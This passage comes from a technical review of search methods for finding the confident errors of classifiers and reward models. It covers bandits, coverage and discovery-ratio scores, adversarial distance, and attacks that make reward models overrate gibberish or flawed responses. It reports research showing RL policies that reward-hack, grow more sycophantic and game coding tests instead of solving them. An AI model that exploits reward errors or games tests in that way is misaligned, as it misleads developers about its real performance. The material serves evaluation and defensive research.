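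Later comparisons were less favorable to the bandit. Bansal and Weld had to rebuild the method and the datasets because neither the code nor the data were public. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, used the rebuilt datasets to compare four search methods, each with 100 queries on random samples of 1,000 cases. They scored each search by dividing the number of errors it found by the number the classifier's confidence scores implied. On the photos, the bandit's median score was no better than the score from querying the least confident cases above the threshold, and a search of their own design scored 1.6 times as high as either. On the two sets of movie snippets, all four methods performed about equally.

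The bandit maximizes the number of errors it finds, so this ratio does not measure exactly what the bandit optimizes. But the ratio already corrects for less confident predictions being wrong more often. The tie therefore suggests that on these photos, the groups and the bandit were no better at finding surprising errors than a simple ranking by confidence.

### When errors do not cluster

The search can beat random sampling only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. The experiments made both conditions likely to hold. On three of the four datasets, the experimenters created the errors by removing whole groups of cases from the training data. In Bansal and Weld's reconstruction, each group removed from the movie snippets was a leaf of a decision tree, which is a set of snippets selected by a few tests on their words. The grouping step describes its groups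 in the same form. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test because nobody chose which kinds of book review the classifier would get wrong.

If errors don't cluster, the bandit can't learn which groups to favor. Suppose a pool of 1,000 cases contains 100 errors, spread evenly over ten equal groups. Whichever group the algorithm chooses, the next query has about a 10 percent chance of finding an error, the same as a random draw. Something similar may be true of strong language models, whose failures on *Humanity's First Exam* clustered only weakly within each family of questions.

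The search can also miss small clusters inside large groups. If a group of 100 photos contains five white dogs and the other 95 photos show cats, three random draws will miss all the dogs about 86 percent of the time. The group then looks safe, and the algorithm uses its remaining queries elsewhere. Smaller groups would help, but the algorithm has to query each group at least once. If there are more groups than queries, it runs out of queries before it can use what it has learned.

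### When the features cannot describe the cluster

Even when errors do cluster, the available features may not show it. A classifier trained on sincere reviews might be confidently wrong about sarcastic ones, such as "best nap I've had in a cinema". A human reader would group the sarcastic reviews together, but if the features only record which words appear, the algorithm scatters them over many groups, putting each with sincere reviews that use the same words.

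Lakkaraju and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier may arrive at its predictions differently for cases with similar features and confidence scores. The search has no information about how the classifier made each prediction, so it may group errors with correct predictions that look similar.

A person can sometimes supply the missing category. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with errors made in detecting toxic comments and asks an annotator whether selected errors belong to the same pattern, such as comments about one demographic group. A second classifier learns to recognize the pattern from the answers. Selecting the errors whose membership was most uncertain worked best, and on several patterns it gave competitive accuracy with 2 to 10 percent of the membership labels. Uncertainty is useful here because the task is to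 find the boundary of a known pattern. The method still needs errors to start from and an annotator who can see what they have in common.

### Asking people to contradict a rule

The bandit can only find cases that are already in the pool. Vandenhof and Law remove this limit by letting people change the cases. They first train a decision tree to imitate the classifier's confident predictions and turn the tree into short rules. One rule might be that a movie review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A bandit algorithm picks a rule, and a crowd worker receives a random matching review from the pool.

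If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it as an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule. "The best film of the year" could become "The best part of this film is the ending, because then you can leave." If the classifier confidently labels the new review positive, the worker has created a confident error that was not in the pool. A worker who can't think of a suitable change rejects the task. Each of these actions has a fixed cost, and each confident error earns one point.

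The bandit uses Thompson sampling instead of upper confidence bounds. It keeps a probability distribution over how often each rule leads to an error, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the rule with the highest value. A rule with few results has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes the highest and the bandit tries it again.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on movie reviews, food reviews and text messages that might be spam. They created blind spots on purpose by discarding a cluster of the training data. Their method earned 67.5 percent more than the bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues on the movie reviews, 32.1 percent more on the food reviews and 68.5 percent more on the text messages. Workers found many of the errors in the pool and wrote many others themselves.

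Little of this improvement came from the bandit, however. The total payoff changed little when Vandenhof and Law picked the rules at random, possibly because workers can write a counterexample to almost any rule they get. Removing the rules lowered the payoff much more, except on the movie reviews, where the rules imitated the classifier poorly. Workers who see a rule know what the classifier seems to rely on, while workers in Beat the Machine have to find this out by trial and error.

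### Bandits for testing language models

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar algorithm to test language models. It generates new questions during the search, so it needs no fixed pool. The search builds a tree in which each question branches into further questions derived from it. It chooses which question to branch from using a UCB score, which is higher when the questions derived from that question have caused failures more often and when the search has tried fewer of them. A language model then writes either a close variant of the chosen question or a question on a new topic.

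When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, a small Llama model failed 71 to 90 percent of them, depending on which benchmark supplied the first questions. It failed 38 to 67 percent of the questions from AutoDetect, an earlier automated method. Huang and colleagues grouped the failures by subject and type of mistake. For the five models they report, the clustering algorithm classed 32 to 51 percent of failures as noise, outside any cluster. This suggests that language models' errors only partly cluster. The search covers only questions with verifiable answers, which excludes most of what reward models judge.

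A bandit can also weight failures by how serious they are. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose which of 70 airline customer-service tasks to rerun with an AI agent. They weighted each failure from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an irreversible action. With 50 trials, the search collected 86 percent of the highest possible score, compared with 25 percent for running the tasks in rotation. But a simple rule that usually reran the task with the highest product of observed failure rate and weight reached 82 percent. Thompson sampling's advantage over rotation shrank as the number of trials grew. Part of the score comes from rerunning tasks that have already failed, because repeated failures of the same task all count.

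Any search that compares many groups will make some harmless ones look bad by chance. Suppose each of 100 groups has an error rate of 5 percent, and the search draws three cases from each. About 14 groups will produce at least one error, so their apparent error rate will be a third or more. A bandit algorithm will sample these groups again and correct some of the misleading estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that it will correct the rest before the budget runs out.

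Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how serious this problem is when language models propose patterns in another model's behavior. For existing search methods, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

Their own method, DISCO, also works like a bandit, with a proposed pattern as each arm. In every round, it selects a pattern, queries the target model and updates an e-value, a running measure of the evidence. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the pattern is real. If the pattern is not real, the expected winnings are no more than the original dollar, so a large sum is strong evidence. At the end, the method reports the k patterns with the largest e-values, choosing the largest k for which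 each of them is at least:

K / (k · α)

K is the number of patterns tested and α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 50 patterns and an α of 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 500, while five discoveries need at least 100 each. DISCO uses the actual number of patterns tested, whereas earlier versions of this test required a limit on K to be fixed in advance. A limit of 100 would double both figures even if the search tested only 50 patterns. In exchange, the part of DISCO that selects patterns receives the evidence only in broad bands, and it drops a pattern once that pattern's e-value passes a preset threshold.

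Madras and colleagues found that applying the earlier test to existing search methods made the results more reliable but reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36 percent for the same number of queries. DISCO recovered some of this loss and found more real patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. The guarantee covers errors caused by chance in sampling, but not errors in the labels themselves.

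### Few applications to reward models

There is little comparable work on reward models. Developers use active querying to choose which preference pairs to label, but mostly to train a better reward model with fewer labels, so they usually query uncertain pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adapts established active-learning methods to this purpose. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) queries near-ties, pairs whose rewards are almost equal, because they are the most ambiguous. Like uncertainty sampling for images, this rule selects confident errors last.

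The same problem arises when a stronger model replaces the human labeler. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that, during training, asks a stronger model to judge the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about.

One selection rule may work differently, but descriptions of it conflict. According to *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), it first picks the prompts for which the language model's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in reward. That would send some confident judgments to the judge. *CoAct* (2026) describes what appears to be the same two-stage method, but says it looks for the least certain pairs. Both papers describe the goal as choosing useful training data, not finding errors.

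*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a bandit algorithm to estimate an AI judge's average scores more precisely, rather than to find its blind spots. Each arm is a single response, and the algorithm has the judge score a response more often if its scores vary more. If a judge gives an answer with an invented citation 8, 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, further queries will only produce a more precise estimate of the same inflated average.

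Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that active querying can even introduce errors into a reward model. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on coding questions and 10 points too rarely on personal advice. In a calibration test with equal numbers of each, the biases cancel and the judge appears to have no length bias. But if active selection picks coding questions 80 percent of the time, the average bias becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favor of longer answers. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to overrate length.

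Du and colleagues therefore estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together, using some trusted human labels. They choose pairs that help separate the two, prioritizing the differences that would most affect the policy. They tested this with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The policy's average loss was 29.1 percent lower than with a similar selection rule that ignored judge bias when choosing pairs. The method protects a reward model from biases that the developers have data to estimate, but it does not search for unknown blind spots.

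None of these methods divides preference data into regions and samples them to find where a reward model is confidently wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for a reward model's failures by steering the generation of new responses, rather than by sampling regions of existing data.

The approach of Lakkaraju and colleagues could be adapted fairly directly to reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a confidence of 0.65 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.62, so the pool would contain every pair of responses with a larger gap. The groups could combine the subject of the prompt with differences in length, format or tone. For example, one group might contain medical questions where the reward model scores the longer answer much higher. A human labeler would then judge whether the higher-scored response was better.

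The search would be harder than with photographs for two reasons. Comparing two long answers takes far more work than recognizing a dog, so the budget would cover fewer groups. The pool would also go out of date, because reinforcement learning changes the responses the policy writes. A region with few examples when the search began could contain much of the policy's output a few thousand training steps later.

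## How to score a search: count, coverage and surprise

The bandit of Lakkaraju and colleagues scores a search by counting the confident errors it finds, since each earns the same reward apart from the cost of labeling. Bansal and Weld object that the count can keep rising while the user learns almost nothing new. They ran a bandit on photos of cats and dogs, using a classifier trained without black cats and "dog" as the critical class. Most of the first five errors the bandit returned were mackerel tabbies near a cage. Once a bandit has found a group full of errors, it can most reliably raise the count by returning to that group.

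A count also doesn't measure how well the errors mark out a blind spot. Five errors from one corner of a region count the same as five spread across it, although the second set shows much better where the region ends. Errors aren't weighted by how common the cases are either, so an error on a rare kind of photo counts as much as one on a kind that the classifier will have to label every day.

### Coverage

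Bansal and Weld replace the count with a measure of coverage. A user who has seen the classifier fail on one photo has learned something about how it treats similar photos, so each error found "covers" the cases around it. The score adds up this coverage over the whole pool:

U = Σ c(x) · sim(x, most similar error found)

The sum runs over every case x that the classifier confidently placed in the critical class, and c(x) is the classifier's confidence. The similarity is 1 for an identical case and falls toward 0 as the distance between the features grows. The score is zero until the search finds an error.

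Suppose a pool contains ten indoor photos and ten outdoor photos, all labeled "cat" with a confidence of 0.9. Two photos of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0. One search finds four photos that actually show dogs, all indoors. Another finds two, one indoors and one outdoors.

| | Four dogs indoors | One dog indoors, one outdoors |
|---|---|---|
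| Count | 4 | 2 |
| Coverage | 7.9 | 14.8 |

The first indoor dog covers itself at 1 and the nine other indoor photos at 0.8, which adds 0.9 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 7.38 to the score. Each further indoor dog only raises its own coverage from 0.8 to 1, which adds 0.18. The first outdoor dog adds another 7.38.

A score with diminishing returns of this kind is called submodular, meaning that a new find never adds more to a set of finds than to a smaller set contained in it. Choosing the best set of errors is intractable even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But if the score is submodular and never falls as finds accumulate, a greedy method, which always takes the error that adds the most, is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

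A real search doesn't know where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld's algorithm has to estimate. For each unlabeled case, it multiplies the estimated chance of an error by the coverage that an error there would add. A case with a 30 percent chance of adding 5 is worth 1.5, while one with a 10 percent chance of adding 20 is worth 2, so the second goes to the oracle first. The algorithm has also divided the pool into clusters, and after each answer it updates the estimates for the cluster that the case came from:

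new chance = (λ · initial chance + errors found in cluster) / (λ + queries in cluster)

The initial estimate is weighted as if it came from λ queries. With an initial estimate of 0.2 and a λ of 5, two errors in three queries raise the estimate to (1 + 2) / (5 + 3), or 0.375. The initial estimate comes from the classifier's confidence, which worked better on all four datasets than giving every case the same initial estimate.

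Bansal and Weld compared this search with the bandit and with a greedy search that knew where all the errors were.

| Dataset | Coverage gained over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective movie snippets | 24% | 63% |
| Positive and negative movie snippets | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

The average share is 60.9 percent. Bansal and Weld call the all-knowing search an upper bound, but it is greedy too, so the best possible score could be higher. The gain over the bandit is unsurprising, since the bandit optimized for a different goal.

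Comparing a search with the simple rule of querying the least confident cases above the threshold is more informative, but the evidence conflicts. Bansal and Weld's search achieved better coverage than this rule on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette used the same datasets and also measured coverage, but found that the rule did better on all four. They repeated each search on 1,000 random samples, so chance is unlikely to explain their result, but their photo classifier and pool sizes also differed from Bansal and Weld's.

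They trace the problem to the formula, which rewards errors *near* confident cases, even if the errors themselves are not confident. Low-confidence errors are easier to find, and a search that collects many of them can cover the pool well. The formula also gives credit for covering cases that the classifier got right. In the example above, the first indoor dog earns 7.38 even if the nine other indoor photos all show cats, which would make the dog an isolated mistake and not part of a blind spot.

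Bennette and colleagues also questioned whether searches need a reward for variety. They measured the average distance from each case in the pool to the nearest case that a search had queried, and found about the same spread for every method, including the bandit and random sampling. They concluded that the searches were probably not getting stuck. But their measure uses pixel distances, and it includes all the queries, not just the errors, so a bandit could sample widely and still find most of its errors among tabbies.

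### Surprise

Neither score considers how many errors the classifier's confidence had already led the user to expect. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected, and call the result the Standardized Discovery Ratio:

SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

The sum runs over the queried cases. Ten queries at a confidence of 0.9 should produce one error, so finding three gives a ratio of 3. The idea comes from the standardized mortality ratio in medical statistics, which compares deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk.

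Ranking searches by the ratio of errors found to errors expected at the stated confidence can reverse the ranking by count. A search that finds 15 errors in 50 queries at 70 percent confidence has a ratio of 1, while one that finds 5 errors in 50 queries at 95 percent confidence has a ratio of 2.

Maurer and Bennette's own search is designed to find surprising errors that are spread out across the pool. Its utility function rewards each error by log(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is about 1.0 at a confidence of 0.65 and 2.3 at 0.9, and subtracts the average distance from each case in the pool to the nearest error found. A simple statistical model estimates which cases are likely to be wrong and is refitted after every answer. On the cat and dog photos, the search's median ratio was 1.2 times the coverage search's, a smaller lead than it had over the bandit.

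The ratio also works for reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.2 between two scores corresponds to 90 percent confidence, so labelers should prefer the lower-scored response in about one of every ten such pairs.

### What a high ratio proves

A ratio above one can be luck. If a calibrated model makes ten independent predictions at 90 percent confidence, it will get three or more wrong about 7 percent of the time.

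Even a high ratio from many queries doesn't prove that the model is overconfident in general. Bennette and colleagues show that if the expected ratio for a random sample is above one, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. Their proof requires random sampling, but a directed search is deliberately non-random.

A model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about particular groups of inputs. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call the resulting loss of accuracy the grouping loss in *Beyond calibration*. They found it in pretrained image and language models, notably when the inputs differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found the same effect in language models' confidence scores.

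In the earlier example of a calibrated cat classifier, 80 of the 100 errors made with 90 percent confidence were white dogs. A search that queried ten of those dogs would have a ratio of 10, the highest possible at that confidence. The ratio would correctly reveal a blind spot, but it would not mean that the classifier is wrong ten times as often as it should be overall. Running a random search on the same pool helps distinguish a blind spot from general overconfidence. If random queries also have a ratio well above one, the overconfidence is general.

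Labeling errors can also inflate the ratio, especially where the model is most confident. Suppose the model is 99 percent confident on each of 100 queries and that confidence is accurate, so the expected number of errors is one. If the oracle mislabels 5 percent of cases at random, the search will show about six errors on average. A high ratio at very high confidence is therefore a reason to check the labels before attributing the errors to the model.

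### Adversarial distance

To find surprising errors, a search needs a clue that the confidence score doesn't already contain. Bennette and colleagues use the amount of change it takes to flip the classifier's answer. The calculation needs no labels and no access to the classifier's internal workings:

1. For each image in the pool, an algorithm called the Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered version that the classifier labels differently. It moves step by step back toward the original while keeping the different label, and ends with a version that is only slightly altered.
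2. The average difference per pixel between this version and the original measures how much change the image needed.
3. A smooth curve fitted to the whole pool gives the change expected at each level of confidence.
4. The adversarial distance is the actual change minus the expected change.

If images with 90 percent confidence usually need an average change of 4 units per pixel to flip the model's prediction, and one of them needs only 1, its adversarial distance is 1 − 4 = −3. The search sends the images with the lowest distances to the oracle first.

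Bennette and colleagues base this on earlier findings that image classifiers rely on two kinds of feature. Some are features a person would also use, such as the shape of a nose. Others predict the label in the training data but have little to do with what people mean by "cat" or "dog", and small changes to the pixels easily disrupt them. A confident prediction that flips too easily may rely on the second kind. In one example, the classifier labeled a dog a cat, apparently because of a light-colored hand in the picture. After a slight alteration, it labeled the picture a dog, and a tool for explaining predictions now highlighted the dog's dark nose. The original picture already contained evidence for the right answer, so the classifier should have been less sure of the wrong one.

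They tested the search on three image datasets (cats and dogs, faces, and shoes), running it 1,000 times on each with 50 queries per run. It had the highest average ratio of errors found to errors expected on all three. On the cats and dogs, where the corrected confidence scores were close to accurate, it found about four times the expected number of errors after 20 queries and more than twice the expected number after 50. The bandit, the coverage search, random sampling and querying the least confident cases all had ratios near one. The first six errors found by the search being tested were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which is consistent with a classifier trained without black cats.

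The coverage search and the least-confident rule found more errors than adversarial distance because they queried less confident predictions. The comparison between adversarial distance and random sampling is the most convincing, since adversarial distance found more errors even though both methods queried predictions of similar confidence.

In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021), Bennette, Dufek and colleagues extended the method to any numerical data. They trained a neural network to imitate the classifier, then used this network to find small changes that would flip the classifier's answer. On a dataset of speech sounds, the search found about twice as many errors as expected. On movie snippets, where the classifier showed little overconfidence, the ratio of errors found to errors expected was close to one, and the other searches found fewer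 errors than expected. On the photos and a dataset of yeast proteins, the ratio fell as the search continued, because the search checked the most suspicious cases first. The researchers suggest using adversarial distance to find the first few errors, then switching to a method that learns from them, such as Maurer and Bennette's, which is slow until it has found an error.

### Choosing a score

Someone auditing a model they didn't build needs to know what kinds of failure it has, so variety matters more than quantity. Coverage is meant to measure variety, but it depends on how well the features capture similarity. Counting distinct failures is simpler. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) counts the customer-service tasks on which an AI agent failed at least once. Branching a single simulated conversation per task exposed failures on 40 airline tasks and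 used 473,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Running five separate conversations per task exposed failures on the same number of tasks but used 903,000 tokens. An auditor should also report the discovery ratio, because varied errors that occur at the expected rate are no evidence of a blind spot.

Repair requires several examples of each failure, so the count has some value here. Huang and colleagues suggest counting failures only up to a limit for each type. With a limit of five, ten failures of one type and two of another score 5 + 2 = 7. When they trained models on the failures their search had found, performance on similar cases improved until about 150 to 200 examples, then leveled off or dropped slightly. They suspect redundant examples were the cause. Bansal and Weld think active learning is probably better than searching for confident errors if the only aim is to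 make a classifier more accurate.

None of the three scores estimates how often a model will fail in use. Suppose a pool has 100 cases in a group with a 40 percent error rate and 900 in a group with a 2 percent error rate. A search that samples both groups equally will find errors in about 21 percent of its queries, but the error rate for the pool is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 percent. Active testing corrects for this kind of uneven sampling. It chooses informative cases with known probabilities and reweights the results because, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a plain average over the chosen cases is biased. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds predictions of the missing labels, which reduces the number of real labels needed for a reliable estimate.

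A developer may also want to know how likely the next case is to reveal a kind of failure that testing has missed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on that probability that stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. In experiments with real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types, bringing the bound below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 labeled sessions. Using an AI labeler and checking only some of its answers reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

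The bound requires test cases drawn at random from the tasks the system will face, or from a distribution that differs from theirs in a known way. Every real failure must also have some chance of being checked by a source that can recognize it. Because the bound weights all failures equally, it can be very low even when a rare, disastrous failure remains undiscovered.

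## Searching for responses that a reward model overrates

Most of the searches described so far choose among existing cases. With a reward model, a search can also create new ones, because a language model can write responses and learn from the scores they get. The search looks for responses that get a high score from the reward model but a low gold reward, which is the score the testers treat as correct. The gold reward can come from a panel of people, a known answer or a stronger model.

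*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests for whether a search has succeeded. The looser test requires two responses to the same prompt that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. Two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so the stricter test requires a response that scores above average on the reward model and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold reward, compared with ordinary responses to the same prompt. If the gold scores follow a bell curve, such a response falls in the lowest 2.5 percent.

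### Ordinary training as a search

Reinforcement learning already performs this search, though nobody intends it to, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely whether or not they deserve their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites a simulation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in which one reward model stood in for the true reward and another learned to imitate it. When a policy trained hard enough on the imitating model's scores, the true reward began to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they use the term reward hacking when a policy raises its score by exploiting a reward model's errors.

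The mathematics shows why small errors can have large effects. Training maximizes r − λD, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(r/λ)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses contains an invented citation. The reward model scores these responses 4 points above the others, which all get the same score. With λ = 1, training multiplies their odds by e⁴, or about 55, and they make up 0.5 percent of the policy's output. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies their odds by e⁸, or about 2,981, and they make up 23 percent.

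Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this. The gap between training on the gold reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. They also show that the change in gold reward from ideal training equals a covariance over the starting model's responses:

change in gold reward = Cov(gold reward, e^(r/λ) / average of e^(r/λ))

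The second term is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability. A developer who has gold scores for a sample of responses can therefore estimate, before any training, whether optimizing the reward model will help. But a sample of 1,000 responses would contain no invented citation about 90 percent of the time, and the estimate would then show no harm. The reason to search deliberately is to find rare responses like these.

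The formula describes an ideal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common reinforcement-learning algorithms fall well short of it, while best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, comes close.

Ordinary training is an inefficient way to find overrated responses. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then looked for errors in its output. The search succeeded on 7.6 percent of test prompts by a looser standard and 1.3 percent by a stricter one. Many of the responses it found were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

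The errors it does find matter in practice because the policy has learned to exploit them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured three known kinds of exploit before and after reinforcement learning on a small Llama model. Sycophancy rose from 34.1 to 67.6 percent in a test of whether the model keeps to correct answers when users disagree. The average summary grew from 142 to 341 tokens. On coding tasks, the share of answers that gamed the tests instead of solving the problem rose from 3.8 to 56.9 percent.

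### What an ensemble can catch

If reward models make different mistakes, a second one might expose the errors of the first. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how different those mistakes are. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. For each task and model size, these 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data.

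The reward models disagreed much more about the responses that a search would select. When two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for a chatbot's answers. Responses that one model ranked first got clearly lower scores from the others. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement.

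An ensemble uses this disagreement to lower the scores of doubtful responses. One rule takes the average score. A more cautious one subtracts the standard deviation, so that a response loses points when the models disagree about it. Here are two bad answers with made-up scores from five models:

| | Five scores | Average | Average minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer | 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
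| Wordy answer that avoids the question | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ensemble corrects the first error, which only one model makes. It does not correct the second, which the models share, and the more cautious rule treats their agreement as a sign of reliability.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, so scores from different reward models are not automatically comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues made them comparable by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

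In one study, ensembles of five reward models were less prone to reward hacking than single models. The best ensembles combined reward models built on different language models. Reward models that differed only in their later training on preferences were less diverse. But even the best ensembles could still be exploited, because all the reward models in an ensemble had similar weaknesses. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats.

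Adding more models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they all share. The error of the average score is the shared error plus the average of the models' individual errors. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 with five models and 0.1 with 100, while the shared error stays the same size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the ensemble grows, training on it approaches training on the gold reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but that hacking persists if the models share errors.

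Beigi and colleagues found that averaging several reward models lowered the rate in the sycophancy test from 67.6 to 49.8 percent, removing about half of the increase caused by reinforcement learning.

### Adv-RM

Disagreement can also guide an attack. In Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, an attacking policy learns to write responses that the target reward model, R₁, scores high and a second reward model, R₂, scores low. They first rescale both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each response, the attacker then earns:

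- R₁ − w · R₂, if R₁ is above a threshold T
- R₁ − C, otherwise

T is the average score that R₁ gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt, so an attack has to score higher than an ordinary answer. C is a constant meant to ensure that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight w was 8, 10 or 12 in the experiments.

The large weight matters because two models can disagree about how good a good response is. Suppose one response scores 4 on R₁ and 1 on R₂, while another scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂. The difference is 3 in both cases, but only the second response is likely to be bad. With w = 10, R₁ − wR₂ is 4 − 10 = −6 for the first and 1 + 20 = 21 for the second.

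Without the threshold, a response that scores −1 on R₁ and −3 on R₂ would receive 29, even though the target already rates it as poor.

A filter then removes weak attacks. It keeps a response only if R₁ scores it above the threshold and the weighted disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level for ordinary responses.

To measure success without human judges, Bukharin and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as correct and trained two smaller reward models on preferences it had labeled. They generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the most disagreement. Every attack on test prompts met the stricter standard, as did 93 percent of those on training prompts. The training figure fell to 73 percent without the filter, 16 percent when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold.

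They also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward, which was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacks. Extreme disagreement is therefore a strong sign of a bad response, while the small differences among ordinary responses are mostly noise. This supports using disagreement to find errors, but subtracting it from the reward throughout ordinary training calls for caution.

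### Who confirms the errors?

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses per method, without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models judged a larger set.

| Target reward model | Attacks confirmed by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Kind of response found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
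| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

The human figures for the two Nemotron models have standard errors of five to six points, so they are not reliably different. Both are far higher than the figures for ordinary training run for too long, where people confirmed 18 to 24 percent of attacks across the three targets. A method that swaps words for synonyms did about as badly.

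The result for the 70B model depends heavily on the judge. With Llama 405B as its only oracle, the search would have missed most of the errors that people saw. Part of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted an attack as failed if a language model's choice changed with the order of the responses. But Llama 405B confirmed 82 percent of the attacks on the 340B model under the same rule. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may also fool the judges. The 70B reward model is built on Llama, so it and Llama 405B could share a blind spot for gibberish buried in a long answer, though one result isn't enough to establish that.

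Adv-RM will miss a response if both reward models overrate it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, and no judge can fix this. Training even steers the attacker away from such responses and toward errors that only the target makes. With w = 10, a response that both models score at 2 gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18.

### Retraining on the attacks

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each response found by the attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and mark the ordinary one as better. They use only ordinary responses that R₁ scores above average for that prompt. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

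Nobody checks the new pairs. If people would confirm only 80 percent of them, roughly the rate for the two Nemotron models, 200 of the 1,000 pairs would train the reward model toward preferences that people don't share.

The repaired reward models still worked better in training. On real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without damaging the policy. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, so anyone relying on that test would have seen little sign of either the problem or the repair.

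### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM needs a second reward model to identify bad responses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting the search to obviously worthless text. Its attacker learns to produce strings of unrelated word fragments, using only the target reward model's score as feedback.

The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and gibberish from the stronger of two attacks an average of 43.8. Each of that attack's 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26.3 points implies odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

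Random fragments scored −3.4 on average, and none beat GPT-5's answer, so the reward model does not overrate nonsense in general. The search had to find particular patterns. In the weaker attack, the score also depended on length. Those responses scored above 30 at their full 2,048 tokens but averaged about 7 when cut to 1,792.

This kind of search can find errors that many reward models share, because it doesn't depend on the models disagreeing. But it finds only errors that a person would notice at a glance. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack without any penalty for moving away from ordinary language. A policy trained with that penalty is much less likely to produce the kind of text the attack found, so these patterns may rarely matter in normal training. They do show that a reward model can rank high on a benchmark and still make extremely confident errors.

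### REFORM

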